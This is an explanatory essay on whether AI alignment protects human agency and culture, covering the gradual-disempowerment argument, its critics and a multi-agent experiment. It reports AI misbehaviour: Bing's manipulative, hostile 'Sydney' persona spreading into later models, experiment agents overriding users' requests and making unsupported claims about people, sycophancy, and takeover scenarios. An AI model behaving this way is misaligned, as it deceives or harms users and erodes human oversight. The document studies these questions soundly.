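# Protecting human agency and culture from AI: how the aim differs from technical alignment, and whether law, norms or design serves it best

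## What is to be protected, and what alignment research aims at

Protecting human agency and culture is an aim within AI governance, the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters want people to keep directing their own creative and social lives, from the books they write to the friendships they form. AI alignment has a more technical aim, which is to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers disagree about whether achieving alignment would also protect human agency and culture. They also disagree about whether law, cultural norms or the design of AI systems should provide that protection if alignment would not.

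Suppose a hypothetical writing assistant has a million users. Each user asks it to make a letter, an essay or a story clearer, and each gets what she asked for. But the assistant has learned one idea of good prose and moves every draft a little towards it, so after a few years the users write more alike than they used to. Most of them would probably say their writing had improved. If they or their readers valued the old variety, though, they have lost something that none of the requests mentioned. Experiments would have to show how far real assistants have this effect. The example assumes an obedient assistant so that we can ask what else could go wrong.

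### What "aligned" means

The best-known narrow definition comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that an AI system is aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, quote his wording and read it as mostly about the operator's own goals. The definition depends on what the system is trying to do, so an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges still counts as aligned if it was honestly trying to please her. Better knowledge would make it more useful but not more aligned. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property "intent alignment" and contrasted it with a system that works at cross purposes to humanity, such as one whose goal is to make paperclips.

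Current usage is looser. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) says alignment is commonly understood as ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with "human intentions or values". Including values widens the target a good deal. Großmann borrows the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of distinct things a system might align with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. The writing assistant follows its users' instructions and, as far as anyone can tell, their intentions. Whether it serves their interests or values is much less clear, and the answer may vary by user.

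Korinek and Balwit break delegation to an AI system into three steps, any of which can fail: the person delegating works out her goals, conveys them to the system, and relies on it to turn them into the right actions. With the writing assistant, all three steps go well a million times. Korinek and Balwit also ask whose goals count. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else, and socially aligned if it pursues goals that take account of everyone it affects. The two differ in how they treat externalities, the economists' term for effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation.

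Their example is Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network and then learns that it increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark is dismayed because he specified too narrow a goal and got a result he did not want. This is a failure of direct alignment. In the other version, he carries on regardless. The system is then doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. Inspecting the model could not distinguish the two failures, because the model and the polarisation are the same in both versions.

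Classifying the writing assistant as socially misaligned is harder than it looks under Korinek and Balwit's formal definition. A society has no reliable way to combine its members' preferences into one complete ranking. Majority votes over three options can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that every method of aggregation short of dictatorship has problems of this general kind. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ordering, which includes only the rankings on which people generally agree. A system violates social alignment when its choices contradict that ordering.

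People probably don't generally agree that varied prose matters more than clear prose. If so, the assistant isn't going against society's wishes, because society has expressed none on the point. Many other cultural questions seem likely to lack an agreed answer too. Korinek and Balwit assign such cases to governance, which has to establish what the social preference is before anyone can align a system with it. They also expect larger groups to agree on less, so a guild of translators might have a settled view on a question where humanity as a whole has none.

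### Human agency and culture

Human agency is people's capacity to form their own aims and act on them with real effect, alone or together. The technical literature uses "agent" in a less demanding sense. Korinek and Balwit apply it to anything that can usefully be described as pursuing a goal, including companies, governments and image classifiers. An agent in that sense may have goals that somebody else installed. If an assistant carries out a man's every wish but also supplied most of those wishes, he has plenty of effect on the world but lacks the other part of human agency, which is forming his own aims.

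Korinek and Balwit observe that simple models in the social sciences take an agent's goals as given and are used to predict what the agent will do. Intent alignment similarly tends to take what the operator wants as its starting point, whereas protecting human agency also involves asking how the operator came to want it.

Culture means beliefs, practices, values, art and media, and the social life in which people pass them on. The definition is broad because the thing is. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'*

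*Too much alignment; not enough culture* (2025) points out that anthropologists work with many definitions of culture, and that culture "lives in context, subtext, and subjective experiences" as well as in words. Developers can benchmark accuracy and, to a degree, safety, but the paper argues that culture is hard to benchmark, so a cultural loss is easier to overlook than a wrong answer. For example, a survey of a million letters could show that their vocabulary had narrowed, but not which jokes had stopped making sense.

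Culture also complicates the idea of forming one's own aims. Korinek and Balwit remark in a footnote that much of human culture, including religion and morals, revolves around "reprogramming humans' goals" so that societies run more harmoniously. People have never formed their aims from nothing, so anyone who objects to AI shaping them has to explain why parents and priests may. One answer is that a single AI system can influence far more people than any parent or priest. Another is that pupils grow up to be teachers and change what the next generation learns, whereas users ordinarily can't retrain an AI assistant.

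### Three things one might protect

Protecting agency and culture may mean protecting an individual's capacity to choose, human authorship of culture, or variety between cultures. These often go together, but not always.

Protecting readers' choice conflicts with protecting human authorship when a well-informed reader prefers machine-written thrillers. A quota for human novelists would preserve human authorship but limit her choice. Without a quota, enough readers like her could put the novelists out of work.

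Authorship and variety can conflict too. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026) finds that developers train and optimise current models for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 spoken languages. It estimates that over 1,000 unserved languages already have the social and digital foundations for inclusion. If a community with few professional writers accepted machine-written schoolbooks and subtitles in its own language, that might help the language compete with English, but much of its new literature would have no human author. Refusing them would keep authorship human, but fewer children would read the language. The quality of the machine-written text also matters. The *Preliminary Report* describes machine translation in Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers, that rendered smallpox as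 syphilis.

Cultural variety can conflict with individual choice, because a culture can stay distinct by limiting what its members take from outside. A village council that keeps AI tools out of the school may protect a local tradition, but it also overrides pupils who want to use them.

The writing assistant leaves choice mostly intact, and arguably authorship too, since each user supplied the draft, but it reduces variety in their writing. If the shared style is American and half the users are Indian, some of the variety between cultures is lost. A remedy designed for individual choice, such as a setting that turns the suggestions off, might then do very little to preserve variety, because hardly anyone wants to turn them off.

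### Where the two aims differ

| | Intent alignment | Protecting agency and culture |
|---|---|---|
| What is assessed | One AI system | A society, including its institutions, relationships and creative work |
| Whose wishes count | The operator's | Those of everyone affected, including people who never use the system |
| Over what time | A task or a period of use | Years or generations, in which the wishes themselves may change |
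| Who must act | Mainly developers | Legislators, courts, schools, unions and buyers, as well as developers |

The contrast over what to assess rests on Großmann's claim that "Alignment does not compose", meaning that well-behaved systems need not add up to a well-behaved whole. In one experiment cited as evidence, Shen and colleagues built both single agents and multi-agent organisations from models trained to follow the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The organisations met business goals more effectively than the single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that neither this study nor the similar ones showed the individual agents to be perfectly aligned beforehand. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that safety training of individual agents does not guarantee good conduct by the group. The same difference between the parts and the whole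 underlies the worry about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them.

Safety assessments have moved some way towards the wider view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, traces risk to a model's interactions with people, organisations and institutions as well as to the model itself. The UN panel wants evaluators to test the deployed system together with its tools, environment and users. That is a clear advance on testing a model alone, but it still covers much less than a whole culture.

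*Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) challenges what it describes as the traditional assumption that a system is safe if it does what it is told. It raises the questions of whose intentions developers encode and whose interests the result serves. When AI affects culture, it is hard to identify everyone affected. A writing assistant affects people who read its users' work but never use the assistant themselves, and children who will learn to write from that work.

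Change over time is a harder problem than either. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for the way an AI system's actions can change the preferences and values by which people later judge it. Suppose the children of the million users grow up liking the common style and find older prose fussy. The outcome fits their wishes but goes against much of what their grandparents wanted. For single systems, Großmann recommends fixing the target in advance. If an AI system had invented the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000, it might well have met the intentions of its day, and later harm should not make it count as misaligned in hindsight.

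That advice is sensible for judging a system but poor for a culture, because fixing the target would freeze one generation's values. Großmann points out that views on gender and acceptable speech have shifted within decades, so change itself cannot be the loss. A more defensible test is whether people brought the change about by arguing with and imitating one another, or whether it was a by-product of a system's default settings. Even this test does not clearly settle the case of the writing assistant, since its users did accept the suggestions.

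Korinek and Balwit name social norms, laws, markets and architecture (what the design of a system permits or prevents) as means to social alignment. They distinguish cases where operators break existing norms, which call for enforcement, from new effects that no norm yet covers. The writing assistant is an example of the second, since no rule forbids a million people from writing alike and few people would want such a rule.

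Some researchers would remove the contrast between protecting agency and technical alignment by defining alignment more broadly. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats AI as a participant in a larger system of people, machines and society, and argues that avoiding harm is not enough to enable human flourishing. Under this definition, protecting agency is part of alignment. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also matters in practice, because responsibility for an alignment target falls first to the people who train models. *Positive Alignment* warns that assistants optimised for a narrow proxy of success risk "paternalistically narrowing the user's moral horizon". The narrower definition of alignment at least leaves open who should decide what flourishing is.

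### How agency became a stated aim of governance

Human agency entered official AI policy through ethics guidelines. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI and listed "human agency and oversight" first. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021, gives culture its own policy area.

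The Pro-Human AI Declaration came from outside government. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) describes how faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations drafted it in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on large-scale risks from technology, announced it on 4 March 2026. Supporters include SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Korinek and Balwit discuss Russell's definition of alignment, among others, so the supporters of the two aims are not opposing camps.

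*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) lists 33 principles under five headings. Several concern agency: people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, systems should "empower, rather than enfeeble" their users, and AI development must not irreversibly limit humanity's control over its own future. The declaration also states that AI should not supplant family, friendship, faith communities or local connections, and that companies should not deprive children of experiences essential to their development.

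The principles cover creative life much less. The preamble lists creators first among the people threatened by a "race to replace", but no principle deals specifically with creative work. The closest is a requirement to label AI-generated content that people could reasonably mistake for human work. Listeners would then know that a machine made a song, but songwriters could still lose work to it.

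The principles also conflict. One protects an adult's choice to use a companion chatbot (an AI system designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support), but the chatbot may replace the friendships that another principle defends. A further principle requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life. This provides a procedure for resolving such conflicts but does not determine the outcome.

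Polling does not settle them either. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely US voters, 73% chose the view that AI should not replace meaningful relationships and that children deserve extra protection, while 15% preferred to let AI serve as tutor, coach or companion if users want it. The institute is also behind the Declaration, and the winning option combines protecting children with protecting adults' relationships. The result shows wide sympathy for the cause but is little evidence of how many voters would restrict an adult's choice.

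Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter), on 15 May 2026. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Holy See Press Office, 2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour and capital in the industrial age. The anniversary links AI to industrialisation as a question about how people live and work together, which differs from the question of whether a system obeys its operator.

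By July 2026 the UN panel's assessment was also treating culture and autonomy separately from alignment. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) lists "cultural benefits, autonomy and child safety" as one of the assessment's seven domains, while the panel discusses alignment failures in its chapter on security and systems. The two subjects still overlap. The *Preliminary Report* describes sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, both as an alignment risk and as a danger to people who turn to chatbots for mental-health support. The chapter on culture and autonomy otherwise concentrates on languages, children and companion chatbots, and its key points do not include human authorship of art and literature.

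## The view that aligned AI can still push people out of their own culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over culture, the economy and government even if every AI system did what its operator intended. The common cause is that AI offers a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, including artist and companion. Firms, governments and individuals can replace people one decision at a time, each for a sensible local reason and without anyone planning a takeover, until people as a whole have little say over where their society is going.

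The six researchers published a conference version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. It is a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting new results. They call an economy or a culture "aligned" when it broadly gives people what they want, which is a wider meaning than the word usually has for AI systems.

### Six claims

The argument rests on a distinction between explicit and implicit influence. People have explicit influence when they act to steer a system, for example by voting or boycotting a company. They have implicit influence when a system depends on their work, attention or consent, whether or not they are trying to steer it. Kulveit and colleagues build on this distinction in six claims. Some describe how societies work now, while others are forecasts or rely on an analogy.

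| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it | Observation |
| 2. People keep them that way through explicit and implicit influence | Observation, though the size of the implicit part is a matter of interpretation |
| 3. If the systems need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken | Forecast, with an analogy to states that live on oil |
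| 4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Forecast, extended from the record of recommendation algorithms |
| 5. Losses in one system make losses in the others worse | Observation that power crosses between systems, plus a forecast of the direction |
| 6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to survive | Forecast |

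In the economy, implicit influence comes from earning and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A woman who buys a coffee benefits from the work of farmers, drivers and baristas, most of whom don't know her. They serve her because she can pay, and she can pay mainly because she can do useful work. If machines did that work more cheaply, her income would fall and the coffee trade would have less reason to cater to her. Her explicit influence would fall too, because a strike does little harm to an employer who has replacements, and only people with money to spend can boycott.

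States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with today's rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and so need their citizens' cooperation less. No society has yet run without human work, so this comparison is probably the closest available test of the third claim, but the evidence is mixed. Even an oil state needs human police and clerks, who can refuse an order, so a state that also automated those jobs might be less responsive than any that exists now. But Norway had built its democratic institutions before it found oil, and it stayed democratic as it grew rich. Strong explicit influence can apparently survive the loss of some implicit influence, at least for decades.

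Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the three systems will correct each other, as a state does when it regulates a market, partly because influence between systems can work against people as easily as for them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing the problem in one system can also move it to another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. A state that regulates AI to protect human culture gains power over what its citizens read and say. The incentive to adopt AI also applies in all three systems at once. Companies lobby against regulation, states compete with each other over AI research, and some people with AI partners are trying to reduce the stigma.

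The tobacco case is less one-sided than this suggests, because governments eventually restricted smoking and attitudes turned against it. The case supports the fifth claim's observation that power in one system can carry over into another. The forecast that this will mostly disadvantage people depends on AI making it profitable to replace them in all three systems at about the same time. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and treats culture as the entry point, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the other two systems.

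### Ideas and their human hosts

The culture chapter is the most original part of the argument and the hardest to check. Kulveit and colleagues take their framework from research on cultural evolution, which treats ideas, customs and stories as variants that compete for adoption. A variant can spread because it helps people, like a bread recipe, or because it frightens them into copying it, like a chain letter that does them no good. Either way, it needs people to spread it.

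Cultural variants have depended on human hosts, which has limited how harmful they can become. Customs that make a community healthier or richer tend to spread with it, and customs that ruin a community tend to disappear when it loses out to its neighbours. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, show how a practice can die out with the people who keep it. Their rule of celibacy harmed nobody else, but it meant the sect could grow only by winning converts, and the sect has dwindled to a handful of members.

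Kulveit and colleagues concede that this limit is loose. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China although it crippled women, presumably because it improved a daughter's chances of marriage. Competition between communities removes customs that stop a society from functioning, but it is much less likely to remove customs that only make many of its members miserable. It is also hard to say which customs serve people when culture shapes what people want. The paper gives the example of the modern Western ideal of individual freedom, which would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. The idea of a built-in limit is therefore a plausible analogy with natural selection, but the paper does not measure how much protection the limit has given.

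The printing press changed how ideas spread and the video camera changed how people made things to watch, but a person still had to read the book or choose the film. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI as the first technology that could gradually replace human thought in every role it plays in culture, receiving as well as creating. Part of this is already observable, as AI systems suggest phrasings, compose songs and take part in conversations. They can also influence what people choose without anyone noticing much. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 practitioners of causal inference an AI agent with a randomly assigned leaning, and the practitioners followed that leaning in 86% of analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rest is forecast, including a growing share of culture that AI systems would exchange with each other and no person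 would see.

### Why people would let it happen

The first pressure towards adoption is that AI supplies things people are short of. Few people have unlimited access to someone else's patience and affection, but a chatbot can be patient at any hour. Kulveit and colleagues point to romantic chatbots and to people who describe a general-purpose model as a close friend. AI can also provide mentoring, therapy and teaching to many users who would otherwise get no help. AI-generated stories, songs and pictures were spreading in 2025 before they matched the best human work, because they were cheap and could be tailored to one person.

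People also need time to learn the dangers of a new medium. They took years to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds. Kulveit and colleagues call this learned resistance cultural "antibodies", and they expect AI to produce subtler versions of all these problems while people are still learning to recognise the first ones.

Network effects would then make it hard to abstain from using AI. If most of someone's friends follow the news through AI summaries and share AI-made entertainment, she loses touch with them by refusing to do the same. The paper compares the end point to the legal system, which most people can hardly deal with except through a lawyer. This is the most speculative of the pressures, but the same mechanism already makes it hard to organise a school event without the parents' group chat.

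None of these pressures requires an AI system to deceive or disobey anyone. Each user gets something she wants, and it would be odd to call her foolish for taking it. AI also may not appear to replace people at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. These teams may win because they are more efficient, even where their work reflects human values less well.

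### What spreads, and how fast

Once AI systems help to write, recommend and summarise, an idea or a style can spread because machines reproduce it easily. The hypothetical writing assistant's style can spread this way even if no user likes it enough to pass it on, since the assistant puts it into millions of drafts. Some of those drafts end up on the web and then in the training data of later models, so the style can outlast the assistant.

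Kulveit and colleagues describe a real case from early 2023, when users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes adopted a distinct personality called Sydney. Sydney was emotionally volatile and defensive about its identity, and could be manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of later models' training data. Independent models were then easy to prompt into similar behaviour. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, needed only a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues interpret this as an early cultural strain that succeeded because machines can easily represent and reproduce it.

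Sydney shows that a pattern can persist in machines and travel between companies through public text. But people did most of the spreading in 2023, because a chatbot with a temper makes a good story. Commercial developers have also suppressed the pattern, and now usually modify their models to keep it from emerging. The authors say the actual harm was small. Sydney therefore supports the claim that AI gives variants a new way to survive, but it does not yet show that they can survive without human hosts.

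The paper treats the speed of cultural change as a separate risk, one that would arise even if AI systems selected only for what people like. Websites already run A/B tests, showing two versions of a page to different visitors and keeping the one that gets more clicks. AI could generate and test far more versions of a story, slogan or political narrative. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to produce more addictive entertainment and more extreme ideologies, displace customs that took centuries to balance competing interests, and leave people less time to develop resistance. Extrapolating from recommendation algorithms is reasonable for addictive content but weaker for ideologies, whose success depends on things a quick test doesn't measure, such as whether believers stay when their belief brings them hardship.

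### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder of two outcomes relative disempowerment. In it, human culture flourishes but matters less. More people make music than ever, but AI systems produce most of the music people hear and select what each listener hears next. Human artists serve niche markets or direct AI systems at a high level. Some tailor their work to AI systems, as video makers already do for recommendation algorithms.

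Many Indigenous cultures in North America today offer a comparison. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work, spread cultural knowledge through digital media and strengthen ties between tribes. In some ways their cultures are more expressive than ever, but they remain marginal within the states around them. A culture can therefore be creatively vital and still have little influence, so a count of human-made songs would be a poor measure of whether people still steer their culture.

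The analogy with Indigenous cultures is much less helpful for understanding how AI could push people out of their own culture. Indigenous cultures became marginal because settlers and governments took their land and, in many cases, sent their children to schools that punished them for speaking their own languages, not because their members kept choosing a more convenient substitute. Kulveit and colleagues use the analogy only for the outcome, but a reader could easily assume it covers the causes too. The paper also accepts that this milder outcome is not obviously bad in itself, but objects that people would be far less able to correct a culture that began to harm them.

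Absolute disempowerment takes two forms. In one, culture develops too fast for people to understand or take part in, and they no longer benefit from it. In the other, culture becomes harmful to them. An ideology that ruined its human followers used to run out of followers, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems kept spreading the ideology.

It is hard to see how this worst case could arise if all the AI systems were aligned, since somebody would have to want the ideology spread. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that somebody usually does. Rival political movements might each run obedient propaganda systems that together produce a culture no movement intended. That answer is coherent, but it assumes the movements wouldn't stop as the damage to their own members became obvious. The milder outcome, by contrast, could follow entirely from people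 getting what they asked for. Both outcomes also require AI to keep improving, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as the assumption those scenarios share.

### Why obedience is not enough

The conclusion about alignment rests on the third claim. Suppose a publisher wants a run of cheap celebrity memoirs full of invented quarrels. Today he has to find ghostwriters, and some will refuse or quietly tone the quarrels down. They can influence what gets published because he needs them. A less obedient AI system might also refuse, but one that does exactly what he intends removes his need for ghostwriters. The better its intent alignment, the more completely it removes that need.

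Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about soldiers and officials, whose ability to refuse an order restrains a government. Each AI system does what it is asked, but the society around it still drifts. The argument holds for implicit influence, because making an AI more obedient can't restore the leverage of the people it replaced.

The conclusion also requires explicit influence to fail, which is less certain. Readers could boycott the memoirs, and a legislature could require consent from the people in them. The same technology might help citizens understand a bill or organise a campaign. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with the competition. Critics such as Tom Davidson expect much more from good alignment than Kulveit and colleagues do.

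The argument also concerns a particular kind of alignment. A system with social alignment in Korinek and Balwit's sense would consider the ghostwriters and readers as well as the publisher, and might decline the job. But someone would first have to settle what society wants from its memoirs, and the publisher would have a strong incentive to buy a more compliant product. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", the alignment of whole societies of people and AI systems, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for it.

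For culture, they would first measure what share of widely consumed content is made mainly by people, and how common and deep relationships with AI have become. They regard limits on AI's role mostly as stopgaps, since anyone who accepts such a limit may lose out to a competitor who doesn't.

### Whether alignment itself wears culture down

Kulveit's group holds that alignment would fail to protect culture. David Manheim and Ram Rachum, two alignment researchers who describe their outlook as conservative, go further in a series of essays on the forum LessWrong, arguing that alignment, as researchers usually present it, would do some of the damage. The first essay, *A Conservative Vision For AI Alignment* (August 2025), warns of AI that removes disagreement and makes personal compromise unnecessary. The second, *Messy on Purpose* (October 2025), defends friction, meaning the limits, boundaries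 and conflicts that get in people's way.

Their case begins with the word "values". A duty to one's parents, a taste for strong tea and a promise to keep are different kinds of thing. Once an engineer treats them all as values, she can put them on a single scale and have a machine maximise the total. The machine can then trade away anything the scale leaves out. Groups also disagree about what belongs on the scale, so any single answer leaves some of them worse off, and a powerful enough optimiser would gradually wear away those groups' traditions. Manheim and Rachum add that people find meaning partly in the conflicts themselves, through arguing, giving way and pushing against a rule as they grow up.

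A town that closes its shops on Sundays illustrates both the charge against optimising a single objective and the charge about friction. An AI system that maximised the town's average satisfaction might well abolish the rule, and the churchgoing minority would lose. The charge about friction applies even without a shared scale of satisfaction. If every resident had her own obedient assistant, which arranged Sunday deliveries from the next town, nobody would overrule the churchgoers, but the rule would stop mattering and residents would no longer have to argue with each other about it.

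The objection to a single objective applies only to some versions of alignment. Intent alignment doesn't require anyone to rank a whole society's values, and Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering leaves contested questions unranked. Under coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. Even then, it is meant to act only where those wishes agree, and the prediction that most disagreements would dissolve could turn out false. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, in *Societal and technological progress*, reject convergence from the start. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's picture of moral progress as sewing together a large, many-coloured quilt rather than seeing a single truth more clearly.

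*Messy on Purpose* also relies too heavily on Arrow's theorem. A flawed method of combining rankings need not erase the losers. Parliaments use imperfect voting rules, and minorities survive them, often with legal protection.

The objection about friction applies to intent alignment too, because obedient assistants are good at removing obstacles. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) raises the similar possibility that AI moderation removes productive disagreements along with harmful ones and so pushes culture towards consensus. But it is hard to say which friction to keep. Courts, markets and elections resolve conflicts with less friction than a feud, and few people think they have made life meaningless. The objection is easier to defend if it covers only cases where AI settles a conflict without the people concerned taking part. The Sunday deliveries would then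 be a loss, though perhaps a small one, while an assistant that helped the residents debate the rule would be fine.

Manheim and Rachum do not reject all alignment work. They propose giving AI systems publicly known responsibilities and limits instead of goals, and handing over control slowly enough that people can take it back. They expect that many of the core technical problems of alignment would remain in such systems, and they admit they have no complete plan.

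### A test with one agent for each user

Neither set of arguments comes with an experiment. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested a related question, whether a group does worse at everyday tasks when each member has a separate AI agent. They used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios. The simulated users had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or the cutoff for getting code into a software release. In each scenario, the researchers compared a coordinator, one agent serving every user, with a team of agents that each served one user. Only some teams could send messages.

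In one of the computing scenarios, four users had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a model produces) but shared a budget of 100 million. The score was the value of the jobs completed as a fraction of the best achievable total, so a team lost points if its agents spent the budget on less important work or left jobs unfinished.

Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, and teams that could not send messages failed completely in two of them. Messages helped, but teams that used them still did substantially worse than the coordinator. In the group orders and bookings, each scenario included a specific request from one user, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator met these requests about twice as often as teams with messages did.

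Much of the trouble in this last setting arose because the agent placing the order often didn't have the request in its context, the text it could take into account. Across four models, the request was sent to that agent in 94–99% of completed team runs but was in its context in only 47–67%. The final order met the request 19–36% of the time when the request was missing from the context, compared with 56–68% when it was present. The agents also behaved badly in ways that a missed message doesn't excuse. In 65–77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the user's request. Teams of two Claude models made unsupported claims about a person in more than half their runs, according to a Claude judge whose verdicts the researchers did not check against human ones. *Worse Together* does not establish that either behaviour caused the gap.

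The fixes varied by setting. A team lead and clearly stated priorities improved matters when agents shared a computing budget. For group orders, letting only a lead check out was about as good as simply trying again. The researchers reran orders that had previously failed:

| Share of failed orders that met the request when rerun | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
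| Only a lead agent could check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout until the agent had read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The experiment is good evidence that giving everyone a personal agent can leave a group worse off, which matters for the proposal that AI delegates should defend people's interests. It is weaker evidence about aligned agents. Alignment research aims to stop agents from overriding requests and inventing claims about people, and an unread message is closer to a software fault than to a conflict between users. The experiment also did not test the mechanism in the third claim, because no one in it lost influence by no longer being needed.

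Applying these results to culture is an even bigger step. The researchers could score a group order because they knew what each user wanted, and those wants stayed fixed throughout the run. What people want from their culture is neither known in advance nor fixed. A single coordinator is convenient for four people's dinner orders, but it would be a strange remedy for culture, because an agent that reconciles a whole society's customs is close to what Manheim and Rachum fear. The message check is a better model for culture because it made each agent consider what other people wanted before acting and put no single agent in charge.

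## The view that good alignment would solve most of the problem

Some AI safety researchers accept that machines may take over most human roles but expect good alignment to prevent the worst outcomes Kulveit's group describes. Tom Davidson, who also studies how a small group could use AI to seize power, makes the fullest case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He calls the notes very rough and says he spent only a couple of days on them, but they drew detailed replies from Kulveit's group.

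He accepts their point that cultural change becomes more dangerous once cultures no longer depend on human labour, but he doubts that all of humanity would lose control. The convincing scenarios he has seen either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people with nearly all the power. He thinks everyone could lose power even if technical alignment were solved, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

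### From ownership to culture

Davidson's argument about culture begins with who has money. If AI does all the work, people stop earning wages, but some still own the companies and data centres. Aligned AI systems can also invest on people's behalf. The systems would have little to spend. Their owners may pay them nothing, and Davidson expects any wages they do earn to fall towards the cost of running them, because companies can quickly add computers and run more copies. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

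People would therefore still be the ones paying for culture, even if AI systems produced nearly all of it. For example, a movement that advocated human extinction would have to find an audience among wealthy people who don't want to die.

Davidson accepts that AI can exploit psychological weaknesses, and says TikTok already does. But he expects a correction, because people who fall for such products visibly do badly and lose status and influence, while people who choose culture that helps them flourish gain both. Others, including later generations, then copy those who are flourishing. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive.

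Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, answered that formal ownership is different from control. Britain still collects taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer sets them or decides how to spend the money. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

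A commenter under Davidson's post objected that kings lost their power through force. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to earlier ones. That looks more like a violent AI takeover than a slow loss of influence. The objection holds for the monarchy but not for the English aristocracy, whose decline was mostly peaceful. However, landowners had no adviser able to tell them when to sell fields and buy railway shares, whereas Davidson's capital owners would have one.

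The argument also assumes that AI systems don't come to own property themselves. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who largely shares Davidson's view, wrote in the comments on the paper's announcement that the argument depends on no powerful society granting AI strong rights before it is confident that AI is aligned. A co-author of the paper replied that he expected this condition to fail first. Roger was most worried about relationships between people and AI, because someone who loves a chatbot may want it to have rights. In that case, cultural change would come before the loss of economic control, which is the reverse of the order Davidson argues against.

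### Whether customers control their own tastes

Kulveit's main reply is that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely determines them. A listener who pays for songs decides which songs make money, but she learned what a good song is from the songs she had heard before. If AI systems supply nearly all the music from her childhood onwards, her spending will reflect tastes that those systems helped form.

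His example of cultural influence without money is American political discussion on Twitter, now X. He says that people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power run anonymous accounts that influence even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems producing culture, so they would still control what shapes preferences. He added that an idea that left people addicted to their phones would make them less influential, and so would tend not to spread.

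Someone answering for Kulveit pointed out that people already publish clickbait. The owners of a clickbait company want whatever earns the most, and an aligned AI system would give them that. Human ownership is therefore a weak safeguard for taste, because the owners may not care how their product affects it.

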